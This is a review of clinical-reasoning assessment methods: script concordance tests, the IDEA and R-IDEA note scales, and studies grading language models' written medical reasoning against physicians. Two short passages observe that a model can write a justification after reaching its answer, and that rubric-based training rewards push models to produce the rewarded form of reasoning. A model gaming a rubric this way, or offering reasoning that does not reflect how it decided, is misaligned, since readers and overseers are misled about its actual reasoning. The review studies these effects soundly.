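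In at least one specialty, real experts who agree about how a finding affects a proposed action usually disagree about how suitable the action was beforehand. Lineberry, Hornos and colleagues (2019), in *Experts’ responses in script concordance tests*, returned to ten Argentine gastroenterologists who had set the key for an existing test. The research team included Bordage, who had criticised the format in 2013, and Carlos Brailovsky, who had helped design it. Nine months after first answering 15 cases, the gastroenterologists answered them again, explained their reasoning, and reacted to their colleagues' reasoning. In 133 instances, a group of them agreed about a finding's effect, and in 118 of these (89%) they disagreed about how suitable the action had been before the finding.

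The test's makers could reply that the questions are only about the effect of the finding, so experts are free to hold different views of the case before they see it. This is a fair defence of the scoring, but it limits what a high score means, because a candidate who agrees with the panel on every question may still disagree with most of its members about what to do for the patient.

The gastroenterologists also had trouble with the proposed actions. In 30 of 150 instances (20%), they wouldn't ordinarily have considered the action, and in 54 (36%) they would have collected more information first. The test makers' guide requires every hypothesis to be plausible in the case. An expert who has to rate a step they wouldn't take is guessing how someone else might reason.

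### Experts who disagreed with themselves

The gastroenterologists were confident in their answers, but the answers often differed from those they had given nine months earlier. The weighted kappa between the two sets, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.33.

This doesn't necessarily make the scoring key unstable, because the key depends only on how many panel members choose each answer. If two members changed their answer from +1 to +2 and two others changed theirs from +2 to +1, every candidate's score would stay the same.

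The inconsistency weakens the argument that partial credit rewards legitimate disagreement. If the same doctor chooses +1 in March and +2 in December, part of the spread in the panel's answers comes from doctors who haven't settled on an interpretation. Some doctors may have learned something new, but that is unlikely to explain so much change in nine months.

Lineberry and colleagues then showed the experts the reasoning behind other answers. On average the experts found it moderately compelling, and in 20% of instances they switched to a colleague's answer. This suggests that some of the disagreement was legitimate, as the test's makers had claimed. Many of the reasons also concerned the differing resources and constraints of the hospitals where the experts worked. A doctor who can get a scan within the hour may sensibly answer differently from one whose patients wait a week, but a candidate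 cannot know which hospital the panel had in mind.

The study is small, and its panel had only 10 members. Gagnon, Charlin and colleagues (2005) found that panels of 10 to 15 gave acceptable reliability, but that high-stakes examinations might need 20. Lineberry and colleagues concluded that the experts' thinking was inconsistent with the usual interpretation of the scores.

### Different numbers for the same reason

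Interviews with surgeons revealed that people who agree can choose different numbers, which is a more basic problem. For the master's thesis *Assessing Decision-Making Skills in Surgery*, Gawad (2018) gave a 72-question test to 29 trainee surgeons and 14 senior surgeons in Ottawa, then interviewed ten of the trainees and five of the seniors about 20 of the questions. All 14 senior surgeons belonged to the test's expert panel.

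One question concerned an obese 50-year-old smoker with a hernia at the site of an old operation. The surgeon plans to repair it with mesh and finds a simple defect 1.5 cm wide. Several participants favored mesh because the man's weight and smoking made another hernia likely. They considered the size of the defect unimportant, but some chose 0, some +1 and some +2. Kreiter had predicted this ambiguity. Under aggregate scoring, these surgeons could have received three different marks for the same judgment.

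The labels on this test's scale probably made the problem worse. They ran from "strongly contraindicated" to "strongly indicated", which describes whether to operate, but the label for 0 was "neither more or less indicated", which describes whether the finding changes anything. One expert panelist changed an answer from +2 to 0 to +1 while explaining it, and asked "why are these numbers so hard?!"

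In *The cognitive process of test takers when using the script concordance test*, Gawad, Wood and colleagues (2020) sorted the difficulties with the scale into five kinds. The thesis gives examples of the numbers people chose.

| What the participant thought | Numbers chosen |
|---|---|
| The plan was right already, and the finding doesn't change it | 0, +1 or +2 |
| The plan is right, but the patient also needs another procedure | −1, 0 or +2 |
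| The plan is right, but the patient's low potassium needs correcting first | −1 or 0 |
| The arguments for and against are balanced | 0 |
| I don't know, or I need more information | 0 |

The choice between 1 and 2 was just as inconsistent. Participants based it on how big an operation the patient needed, how many reasons they could think of, or how sure they felt, and the same person might use different rules for different questions. Some trainees chose moderate answers to avoid seeming bold, while a few tried to appear confident. Gawad saw neither habit among the senior surgeons. Lineberry and colleagues had found that avoiding the ends of the scale raises scores, so trainees who choose moderate answers to avoid seeming bold will tend to gain marks.

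Better labels and instructions could prevent some of these problems, but not those that arise when the experts lack the relevant knowledge. Only one of the hospital's 25 general surgeons treated melanoma, a skin cancer, and the senior surgeons Gawad interviewed found the melanoma questions difficult. They worked out answers from what they knew about other cancers. Some of the votes in the key were therefore educated guesses, and a trainee who had just studied melanoma could know more than the panel and lose marks for disagreeing with it.

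The interviews also gave some support to the theory behind the test. A senior trainee who had seen a similar case of bowel bleeding answered quickly from that experience, while another at the same level, who had never seen one, worked slowly through surgical principles. Gawad, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *How do cognitive processes influence script concordance test responses?*, concluded that people use illness scripts when they have them, but that knowledge gaps, wording, disagreement with the plan and wanting to make an impression also affect their answers.

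These interviews can't show how often each problem occurs, because Gawad chose the 20 questions to cover a range of response patterns, including many on which people had disagreed. Participants also explained their answers after the test, not during it. Gawad was a trainee in the same department, which may have influenced what colleagues were willing to admit.

### Students whose reasons matched the experts'

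The strongest evidence for the test comes from Australia. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2019), in *expert responses in script concordance tests*, welcomed the close study of how experts answer. In 2020 they published their own study, in which 209 senior medical students answered between 11 and 15 questions each and had to write down their reasoning before choosing a number. Wan and colleagues compared the students' reasoning with that of a 15-member panel.

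| Credit for the answer | Answers | Reasoning judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,679 | 1,673 (99.6%) |
| Partial | 700 | 696 (99.4%) |

Faulty reasoning accompanied 99% of the answers that earned no credit. If results like this held for examinations in general, examiners could safely score answers without examining the reasoning behind them.

The choice of questions favoured this result. The researchers had changed or discarded any question on which the panel's answers split into two groups or scattered across the scale. They also used simple cases. In their example, a man has sudden chest pain and breathlessness, the hypothesis is pulmonary embolism, and the new finding is a swollen right leg with dilated veins. A student who says the finding supports the diagnosis has almost certainly thought of a clot in the leg, because it is hard to think of a wrong reason for that answer.

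The coding may also have inflated the agreement. The first author alone compared the students' explanations with the experts', so we don't know whether another reader would have agreed. He or she coded the reasoning behind 322 student answers as faulty, and only ten of those answers (3%) earned any credit. That is surprisingly few, because a student who reasoned badly would often choose a credited answer by luck. In the vertigo example, three of the five possible answers earn credit. Either the faulty reasoning nearly always led students away from the credited answers, or the first author tended to judge the reasoning by the answer that followed.

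The published counts may be incomplete. In one question, a man had had stomach pain for three days, and antacids relieved it. Most of the panel thought this made an endoscopy much less appropriate. Wan and colleagues report that a significant number of students chose "more appropriate" because they assumed the pain had come back or persisted, and these students got no credit. They class such answers as having sound reasoning but no credit, yet they count only three in the whole study. They later reworded the case to state that the man had never had similar pain.

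The students were taking a voluntary, anonymous practice test, so they had no reason to game it. Having to write a reason first may also have made them think more carefully than they would in an examination. Wan and colleagues point out that the students' average score, 69%, was close to the 67% average in the later examination, which suggests that the volunteers were fairly typical. But similar scores don't show that students reasoned the same way both times.

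An earlier study by Power, Lemay and Cooke (2017) had found the mismatches between reasoning and answers that were rare in Australia. According to Wan and colleagues, paediatric trainees in that study wrote reasons for their answers to six cases. Some reasoned badly but chose a good answer, others reasoned well but chose a poor one, and some misread the question.

Wan and colleagues suggest that the gastroenterologists disagreed because their cases were complex and controversial, and that simple cases avoid such disagreement. They are probably right, but this is an awkward defence because the test was designed for uncertain situations. The evidence that answers reflect reasoning is best for the questions most like multiple-choice ones, where this format is least needed.

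### Screening the experts' answers

If some of the panel's votes rest on mistakes, examiners could remove them before calculating the key. *Script concordance test issues, the trail of expert calibration* (Perdrix and two colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding such votes. Sixteen experienced physiotherapists answered 21 questions and briefly justified each of their 336 answers.

One method was statistical. The researchers used a Rasch model, which predicts each answer from the general pattern of answers:

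$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = B_n - D_i - F_j - T_k.$$

The left side is the log odds that an expert chooses point $k$ on the scale rather than the point below it. $B_n$ is the expert's estimated ability, $D_i$ the difficulty of the question, $F_j$ the difficulty of the area (diagnosis, investigation or treatment), and $T_k$ the difficulty of moving up to point $k$. The model flags an answer that is far from its prediction. It uses only the numerical answers, so it can't detect an expert who chose the same answer as everyone else for a reason that contradicts that answer.

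The other method was to read the justifications. The researchers found 37 answers (11%) that seemed to conflict with the expert's own reason, and graded the strength of the evidence for each conflict. The evidence was strong if the contradiction was undeniable or the expert admitted being unable to justify the answer. It was weak if the justification was incomplete, since there may have been no conflict.

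| Reading of the justification | Flagged by the statistics | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence of a conflict | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Moderate evidence | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Weak evidence | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Consistent with the answer | 8 | 291 | 299 |
| **Total** | **11** | **325** | **336** |

The two methods flagged mostly different answers, and the statistics flagged none of the six answers that most clearly conflicted with their justifications. Excluding the 20 weak cases, about 5% of the answers conflicted.

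Checking whether experts' reasons fit their answers can also miss errors. One physiotherapist, Expert 12, gave four of the 11 answers that the statistics flagged. The reasons fitted the answers, so the readers had seen nothing wrong. Two researchers then independently checked the answers against the principles of physiotherapy, and both judged them invalid. Expert 12 had reasoned consistently from mistaken beliefs. Perdrix and colleagues write that the eight flagged answers with consistent reasons would have been wrongly excluded, but Expert 12's answers seem to have been among those eight.

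They recommend using the statistics to decide where to look and having a reader decide what is wrong. Removing answers on statistical grounds alone made the experts look less alike, although examiners want panel members to be interchangeable. The researchers didn't test whether either kind of screening changes candidates' scores. The effect may be small, since the strong and moderate conflicts amount to less than one vote per question.

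An expert can also make up a justification after choosing the answer, and the same can happen with the reasoning that language models write. Reading the reasons can expose a contradiction, but it can't prove that a consistent reason led to the answer.

### What agreement with the key can show

Examiners can reasonably treat the key as evidence of which way experienced clinicians think a clear finding points. Clinicians can judge the direction without first agreeing about the patient, and the Australian students' explanations support this for simple cases. The key is weaker evidence of how far a finding should change a doctor's mind, because people who agree about the patient may still disagree about what +1 means.

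Partial credit is the hardest to justify. Two panel members may choose 0 because they have considered the finding and think it irrelevant, because they don't know the answer, or because their hospital would treat the patient differently. The formula gives candidates the same credit in each case. Matching a number that some experts chose isn't enough to show that a candidate's view is defensible.

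To find out which minority answers deserve credit, examiners would have to ask panel members whether they would consider the proposed action, how suitable it seemed before the finding, and why they changed their minds. This would make the format less convenient, since panel members normally only choose numbers. These questions may be more worthwhile in teaching, where Lineberry and colleagues see a better use for such cases. A teacher can ask experts why they disagree without deciding how many marks each explanation deserves.

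## Rating scales for written diagnostic reasoning

Examiners can ask a doctor to explain a diagnosis in writing and then grade the explanation. This is closer than any other medical assessment method to grading a language model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. Doctors already write such explanations every day, because the admission note for a new hospital patient includes an assessment of what is probably wrong and why.

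### The IDEA scale and its revision

Baker and colleagues created the IDEA scale for medical students' admission notes. The letters stand for an interpretive summary of the case, a differential diagnosis (a list of possible diagnoses, with one named most likely), an explanation of that choice, and the alternative diagnoses, with reasons. Raters scored each part on a three-point scale but had little guidance on what each score meant. In one test with 22 trained raters, agreement ranged from 0.29 to 0.67 across items. Scores correlated at 0.24 with students' final grades in internal medicine, so the two shared about 6% of their variation.

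Schaye, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, tried to make the marks less vague. Four physicians in New York read 90 notes in three rounds, discussed their disagreements, and wrote a description for each mark, producing the revised IDEA scale (R-IDEA).

| Part | Marks | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 0–4 | One mark each for key risk factors, the main complaint, its time course, and medical terms that sharpen the picture, such as "affecting one joint" |
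| Differential diagnosis | 0–2 | One mark for a list that is only implied or vaguely ranked, two for one that is explicit and explicitly ranked |
| Explanation of the leading diagnosis | 0–2 | One mark for citing one objective finding, two for citing at least two |
| Alternatives explained | 0–2 | The same, for at least one alternative diagnosis |

A note can score 10 out of 10 in three sentences, as this invented one does for the woman who became breathless after her knee replacement: "60-year-old woman, ten days after knee surgery, with acute breathlessness and pleuritic pain since this morning. Pulmonary embolism is most likely, given her swollen calf and low oxygen. Pneumonia is less likely, given no fever and a clear X-ray." The trainee who suspects a clot in every breathless patient could have written the same note.

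A note that misdiagnosed heart failure as a clot could also score 10, as long as it ranked its diagnoses and cited enough findings. The four physicians didn't have the patients' full charts, so they judged only whether a note demonstrated reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate. They expected supervisors to judge both. A student rubric from the Stritch School of Medicine, adapted from IDEA, requires students to define the key features of each diagnosis accurately for full marks, so its raters have to know the medicine.

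The descriptions made marking more consistent. Three of the physicians scored the same 50 notes with an agreement of 0.84, compared with 0.55 for the original scale in an early trial on 15 notes. The 0.55 figure is very uncertain, and the raters in the main test had helped to write the scale. Schaye and colleagues didn't report how consistent a trainee's scores would be across patients, which is a harder test because of content specificity. They also didn't compare the scores with any other measure of the trainees' ability.

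### Essays, notes and other tests

A diagnostic justification essay covers similar content at greater length. Students often write it after examining an actor who plays a patient, and they explain how the findings led to the diagnosis and why they count against the alternatives. Some raters give an overall mark, while others use a checklist. *Transformation and articulation of clinical data to understand students' clinical reasoning* (2025), a review of research on how students put cases into words, found that 21 studies (55%) looked at key concepts and professional vocabulary. The rubrics often came with a list of expected terms.

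*Clinical reasoning assessment methods* (Daniel, Rencic and Durning, 2019) reviews these methods alongside the multiple-choice, key-feature and script concordance tests. Written notes are part of a doctor's real work, and their scores correlate reasonably well with course grades and other examinations. But agreement between raters is generally only fair to moderate. Raters disagree about how strict to be, which details are relevant, and whether a complete note is better than a concise one.

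Essays have the same weakness as patient management problems. Reaching a reliability above 0.8 with short essay answers took 20 answers, five and a half hours and two physician raters. The essays didn't appear to add validity beyond multiple-choice questions, and their scores didn't correlate with programme directors' ratings. With a specific rubric, non-physicians' scores correlated at 0.87 with physicians' scores. Using non-physician raters saves money, but the correlation also suggests that someone who can't judge the medicine can recognize much of what a detailed rubric rewards.

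A written note also leaves things out. In chart-stimulated recall, an examiner reads a doctor's note and then questions the doctor about it. Daniel and colleagues report that the questioning yields information missing from the note.

### Why form works as a signal, and when it stops

R-IDEA gives points mostly for recognisable form, such as a summary, a ranked list of diagnoses, and explicit reasons for and against them. Schaye and colleagues themselves suggest that, without clinical knowledge of the case, the summary is harder to rate than the other three parts. *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* (2025) describes an attempt to automate the marking by detecting five kinds of text: diagnoses, diagnostic categories, words that rank them, data, and words that link data to a diagnosis.

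This design is reasonable for the scale's original purpose, which was to provide a shared standard for giving trainees feedback. Teachers could use it after a 15-minute introduction. Telling a trainee "you gave no reason for ruling out pneumonia" is useful even if the diagnosis was right. Form also helps whoever reads the note next. A supervisor who sees "no fever and a clear X-ray" can check both claims and notice what is missing.

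The form of a note can also be fair evidence of a busy trainee's thinking. Writing down two findings against pneumonia takes time, and a trainee who never considered pneumonia is less likely to do it. But the score partly measures effort. In the New York study, the 252 notes received only a quarter of the available marks for alternative diagnoses. Schaye and colleagues thought this was probably because trainees spent less time explaining the alternatives, not because they lacked a separate skill.

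A language model has learned from vast amounts of text in this form, and writing another paragraph of it takes almost no extra computation. When every writer can produce the form regardless of what led to the diagnosis, its presence no longer distinguishes good reasoning from bad. Developers who use rubric scores as training rewards give the model a further incentive to produce it.

### GPT-4 against physicians

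An early comparison showed high marks for form alongside errors in content. In *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (2024), Cabral and colleagues in Boston gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, 20 teaching cases, each with four stages from the patient's arrival to the test results. According to the American Hospital Association's *Clinicians and Chatbots*, 21 attending physicians (fully trained doctors) and 18 residents (doctors in specialist training) each worked through one case. The median scores are from HealthDay's *ChatGPT Capable of Clinical Reasoning* (2024), and the other figures are from MDedge.

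| | GPT-4 | Attending physicians | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median R-IDEA score | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Estimated probability of scoring 8 to 10 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Responses containing incorrect reasoning | 13.8% | 12.5% | 2.8% |

The hospital's announcement, *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (Mitchell, 2024), said the program was also "just plain wrong" significantly more often. That fairly describes the comparison with residents, but the difference between the program and attending physicians was about one response in 80.

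The groups ranked in the same order by score and by error rate, with GPT-4 highest on both and the residents lowest. Three groups are too few to establish a pattern, and longer answers have more room for error. Still, the scale didn't penalise errors enough to change the order. GPT-4 also did no better than the physicians at finding the right diagnosis or at listing the diagnoses too dangerous to miss.

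### Nearly perfect scores in 2026

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, from the same Boston group, later reused the 20 cases to test o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September 2024. Their paper, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, April 2026), reports that the model got full marks on R-IDEA for 78 of 80 responses. In the earlier results, GPT-4 got full marks for 47 of 80, attending physicians for 28 of 80 and residents for 16 of 72.

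The instructions helped o1-preview's R-IDEA scores. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, explains that the prompt asked for a summary of the problem, a ranked list of diagnoses and a justification, which are the parts scored on the scale. On the same cases, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of the dangerous diagnoses at the first stage, which was not significantly better than GPT-4 or either group of doctors. That comparison included only 18 cases, so it could have missed a real difference, but any such difference was clearly much smaller than the one in R-IDEA scores.

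The *Science* paper has stronger evidence of the model's diagnostic skill than the R-IDEA scores. The physicians in the second column could use ordinary resources such as internet searches, except in the emergency-room tests, where two attending physicians worked from the same records as the model.

| Task | Physicians | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Management decisions, 5 cases (median marks) | 34% | 89% |
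| Diagnosis with reasons for and against, 6 cases (median marks) | 74% | 97% |
| 76 emergency patients on arrival (exact or very close diagnosis listed) | 55% and 50% | 67% |
| The same patients on admission to a ward | 79% and 70% | 82% |

The second task is a structured version of the justification essay, with marks for findings that support or oppose each diagnosis as well as for the final diagnosis. o1-preview's lead over the physicians on this task narrowly missed statistical significance, and GPT-4 had already scored 92%. In two further tasks, o1-preview included the right diagnosis in its list of possibilities for 78% of 143 difficult published cases, and it estimated the probability of disease about as well as GPT-4.

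The emergency-room test, which evaluated the full release of o1, is the most convincing because it used real patients' records and the physicians who graded the lists didn't know which came from the model. But they graded only the diagnoses, so the results support the claim that the model reaches good diagnoses but provide little evidence about whether its written reasons were sound.

### What a ceiling does to a scale

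When nearly every response gets the maximum, a scale has a *ceiling effect*. It can't tell a very good response from an excellent one, and it would give a later, better model the same score as o1-preview. It also becomes less reliable as a way of ranking. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences:

$$R = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{real}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{real}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}.$$

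The New York trainees' scores had a variance of about 4. An agreement of 0.84 implies that about 3.4 of this came from real differences between notes and 0.65 from raters' errors. If a set of language models wrote notes so uniform that the real variance was only 0.1, the same errors would give a reliability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.65), or 0.13. Raters would probably make smaller errors near the top of the scale, but they would still have few differences to detect.

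High agreement between raters doesn't always mean they can reliably tell better responses from worse ones. Two physicians agreed on the score for 79 of o1-preview's 80 responses, with a kappa of 0.89. But almost none of those responses were mediocre, so the agreement shows little about how well the physicians could rank responses of mixed quality. When physicians graded the emergency-room diagnoses, which varied more in quality, they agreed on only 54%, with a kappa of 0.51.

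The pass mark doesn't transfer either. Schaye and colleagues' panel set the threshold for a high-quality note at 6 by combining the lowest and highest cut-offs its members would accept, the failure rates they would tolerate, and the scores of the 252 notes. Just over half the notes passed. A threshold that depends partly on how many trainees a panel is willing to fail has no obvious meaning for a language model.

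### High marks for reasoning, middling marks for answers

Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, applied that threshold to models' chains of thought. They wrote 20 difficult blood-cancer cases in which models had to request information before giving a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, used an adapted R-IDEA scale to score 1,008 passages from the 17 models that revealed their full reasoning. The average score was 8.2, and 91% of the passages scored 6 or more. Yet all 32 models in the study averaged only 56% accuracy.

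The marks for each part, as a share of the maximum, differ sharply from those of the New York trainees.

| Part | Trainees' notes | Models' reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 84% | 77% |
| Differential diagnosis | 50% | 89% |
| Explanation of the leading diagnosis | 44% | 91% |
| Alternatives explained | 25% | 78% |

The table shows that the models gained most on the explicit lists and reasons that trainees often leave out. It can't show who reasoned better, because the cases, raters and exact wording of the scale all differed.

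The gap between form and content is clearest in the differential diagnosis. The models earned 89% of the marks for the breadth and ranking of their lists. When Braitsch and colleagues compared the lists with those of specialists, the average across all 32 models was 44%, and every model scored lower on this component than on the other two. They caution that doctors can reasonably disagree about which alternatives belong on a list, which makes this component the hardest to grade automatically.

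Across the 17 models, reasoning scores correlated with accuracy at 0.56, so models with higher reasoning scores also tended to give better answers. The claim in the paper's abstract that the two "decorrelated" is too strong. The study doesn't test whether the reasoning score predicts anything that a simpler measure doesn't. One such measure, the share of available information that a model requested, correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 0.69.

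The scores also depend on an AI judge whose reliability on this scale is uncertain. The published agreement with a human expert, a weighted kappa of 0.80, is for a different judge, which graded the answers. The researchers checked 50 of the reasoning scores themselves but reported no agreement figure for them. Two of the three top-scoring models came from Anthropic, which also makes the judge, so their high scores may reflect better reasoning or a bias in the judge towards a familiar style.

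Well-written reasoning may mislead readers as well as raters. Braitsch and colleagues cite research by Wysocki and others in which AI-written explanations made health professionals more likely to over-rely on a model and to confirm what they already believed. A stated reason helps a reader who checks it against the patient's chart, but it may do harm if the reader assumes someone has already checked it.

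### Grading against an expert's reasoning

One way to reward content is to give the rater an expert's reasoning for each question. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* presents MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult medical questions for which physicians wrote out the necessary steps. A judge model checks whether each step appears in another model's reasoning, and the score is

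$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{expert steps found in the model's reasoning}}{\text{all expert steps}}.$$

The researchers compared several automatic methods with human experts' scores for 12 models.

| Automatic method | Correlation with experts' scores |
|---|---|
| Judge model with the expert's steps | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Judge model without them | 0.01 to 0.27 |
| Measures of similar wording | −0.17 to 0.45 |

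Without the expert's steps, the judge had to determine which steps a question needed. Its scores were also far too high, averaging 0.82 to 0.91 across the 12 models, compared with 0.45 to 0.76 from the experts. Even with the steps, scores depended on which model was the judge. Seven larger models scored the same set of reasoning at 0.52 to 0.55, while three small ones scored it at 0.70 to 0.89. With a capable judge, the method took about five hours, compared with 62 for human experts.

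The human experts were also checking for the listed steps, so the high correlations show that a judge model can find those steps about as well as a person can, but not that covering the steps is the same as reasoning well.

The formula has two gaps that are easy to recognise from the older examinations. It subtracts nothing for false or irrelevant statements, so a model can gain marks by writing more, as candidates could by ticking more options on a patient management problem. It also weights every step equally. In one example, a man develops pneumonia a week into a hospital stay, and the question asks which microbe is the most likely cause. The model recognised a bacterial infection and then a hospital-acquired pneumonia, but named the wrong microbe. It scored two out of three despite missing the step that decided the answer, whereas a key-feature examination would have given it no marks.

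These gaps may help explain why the models ranked so differently on reasoning and on answers. MedGemma-27B, a fairly small medical model from Google, had the best reasoning score, 0.77, but answered only 38% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 got the most questions right, 69%. The researchers suggest, among other explanations, that some models may have seen the answers in training. A model that writes tersely could also lose marks for steps it took but didn't spell out.

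## Script concordance and staged-case tests given to language models

OpenAI's o1-preview earned almost perfect marks for its written reasoning in Brodeur and colleagues' study. On script concordance questions, where it had to choose a number instead of writing an explanation, it did worse than GPT-4o, a general model OpenAI had released four months earlier.

That result comes from Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues. They collected 750 questions from ten datasets covering several countries and specialties. Nine of the datasets had never been released, which makes it less likely that the models had seen the answers in training. They compared the models' results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. They tested four models for the preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* in February 2025, and ten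 for the version that *NEJM AI* published that October. The October scores below come from PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* A reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

| Model | Kind | Score | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Reasoning | 67.8% | October 2025 |
| GPT-4o | General | 63.9% | October 2025 |
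| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 58.8% | February 2025 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 58.2% | October 2025 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 55.5% | October 2025 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | General | 54.4% | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Reasoning | 52.1% | October 2025 |

The models matched or beat students on several of the examinations, but none reached the level of senior residents or attending physicians. Three of the four reasoning models in the table scored below GPT-4o, but the fourth, o3, had the highest score, so training a model to reason at length doesn't always lower its score.

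All these models are now old, and nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models on the same questions. The code repository for ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard* lists the script concordance benchmark as "Coming soon".

McCoy and colleagues stressed that the scores were much lower than models usually get on multiple-choice tests. Gong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* that the leading models scored 84% to 90% on questions in the style of the US licensing examination. But the two sets of scores aren't comparable, because even experts can't expect to score close to 100% on a script concordance test. In the vertigo example, the average member of the panel that set the key would score 78%, since those who chose 0 or +2 would get only partial credit. The comparison with doctors on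 the same questions is fairer, though any of the 300 attending physicians who had sat on the panels would have gained marks from their own votes.

### Overconfidence or a habit with the scale

The models also spread their answers over the scale differently from the experts. Reasoning models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely, according to a passage of the paper that Pittman quotes in *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician*. About 30% of the questions contained a red herring, a finding that should have changed nothing. Doctors recognised these, but the models treated them as significant about 90% of the time, according to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*.

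McCoy and colleagues called this "striking overconfidence". An October 2026 review, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, similarly concludes that training models on chains of thought may encourage them to commit too early.

The frequent use of −2 and +2 is weak evidence for this. Aggregate scoring gives less credit at the ends of the scale, so a model that chooses +2 where the panel chose +1 loses marks even if it gives the finding the same weight as the panel did. On the invented three-question test, this habit alone cut a candidate's score from 78% to 42%. The difference between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is only 16 points, so response style could in principle account for all of it.

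Gemini 2.5 Pro's 52.1% is also about what a candidate with no medical knowledge could earn by answering 0 every time on the three tests that Lubarsky and colleagues examined, though those tests used different questions. Since Gemini clearly knows some medicine, its low score probably reflects how it judged the strength of the findings, or how it used the answer scale, more than what it knew.

The models' responses to red herrings are better evidence of a real fault. A model that uses the ends of the scale freely should still choose 0 for a finding it considers irrelevant. ICT&health (2025) reported that the models tried to justify these findings instead of dismissing them, often with confident but incorrect reasoning, which a different reading of "+1" would not explain.

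Even so, the boundary around 0 is unclear. A finding that is 1.2 times as common in patients with a disease as in those without it would raise a probability of 10% to about 12%. A model that reserves 0 for findings with no effect would choose +1, while a doctor might reasonably consider the finding irrelevant and choose 0. The surgeons in Gawad's interviews chose 0, +1 or +2 to express the same opinion, so models may well do something similar.

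Some evidence suggests that how certain a model appears is partly a habit. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes a framework that raised one model's rate of asking clarifying questions from under 8% to 97%. Better medical knowledge is unlikely to explain a change that large.

Researchers could separate response style from misjudgment in several ways, some of which need only the answers they already have:

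- They could score direction alone by converting everyone's answers to the three-point scale. If the models then caught up with the doctors, the gap would have come from strength and not direction. Errors on red herrings would still count.
- They could rescale each model's answers. On half of the questions, they would work out which of the panel's numbers each of the model's numbers usually corresponds to, then apply that conversion to the other half. The doctors' answers would need the same treatment, because it could raise their scores too.
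- They could use a balanced set of questions, so that no fixed habit pays.

None of these would show whether a model that chooses +2 gives the finding decisive weight. To find out, researchers could ask the model for the probability of the diagnosis before and after the finding. A rise from 30% to 45% would mean the model is using +2 loosely, while a rise from 30% to 95% on weak evidence would mean it is overconfident. No one appears to have published any of these analyses for the 750 questions.

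### Questions built from emergency records

Most comparisons between doctors and AI use simulated or tidied-up cases, as noted in the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026). In *ER-Reason* (2025), Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, including McCoy, wrote script concordance questions from the records of real emergency patients at a large academic hospital. They posted the paper in May 2025 and later updated it with models from as late as December 2025.

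Each of the 194 cases starts with a one-line summary and a list of three to five possible diagnoses. At each step, the model receives a new finding paired with one of the diagnoses. It rates the finding's effect from −2 to +2, gives a one-sentence reason and ranks the whole list again. Unlike in the traditional test, later questions build on earlier ones. Two emergency physicians independently answered each of the 787 questions, and a third settled their disagreements. The 2,555 physician annotations consist of three per question plus a final ranking for each case.

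The researchers dropped aggregate scoring, which would have needed a much larger panel. They compared the models' ratings with the doctors' consensus using weighted kappa, in which the penalty for answering $j$ when the doctors answered $i$ is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{|i-j|}{4}.$$

Kappa penalizes answering +2 instead of +1 a quarter as much as answering +2 instead of −2. It also corrects for chance matches, so a model that always answered 0 would score zero, not the roughly 50% it could get under aggregate scoring. But kappa still combines errors of direction and size in one score. Answering −1 instead of +1 gets the direction wrong, yet it receives the same penalty as answering +2 instead of 0. Mehandru and colleagues don't report a score for direction alone.

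They do report how well each model's ranking of the diagnoses correlated with the doctors' ranking. This comes closer to removing the effect of response style, because a ranking has no extreme ratings for a model to overuse.

| Model | Agreement on ratings (kappa) | Correlation with the doctors' final ranking | Correct final diagnosis | Ratings other than 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.691 | 0.610 | 65.5% | 429 |
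| GPT-5.2 | 0.677 | 0.634 | 69.6% | 354 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.676 | 0.627 | 70.1% | 323 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.672 | 0.562 | 62.4% | 374 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.662 | 0.602 | 63.4% | 418 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.657 | 0.601 | 68.0% | 318 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 0.652 | 0.573 | 64.2% | 737 |
| Phi-4 | 0.538 | 0.443 | 49.5% | 672 |

The last column suggests that models differ greatly in response style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking gave more than twice as many non-zero ratings as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the two agreed with the doctors almost equally well. About one in eight of the Claude model's non-zero ratings didn't match the change in its own ranking, so its ratings are an imperfect guide to what it concluded. The counts of non-zero ratings are rough because they come from this comparison of ratings with rankings, which may omit ratings that left the ranking unchanged.

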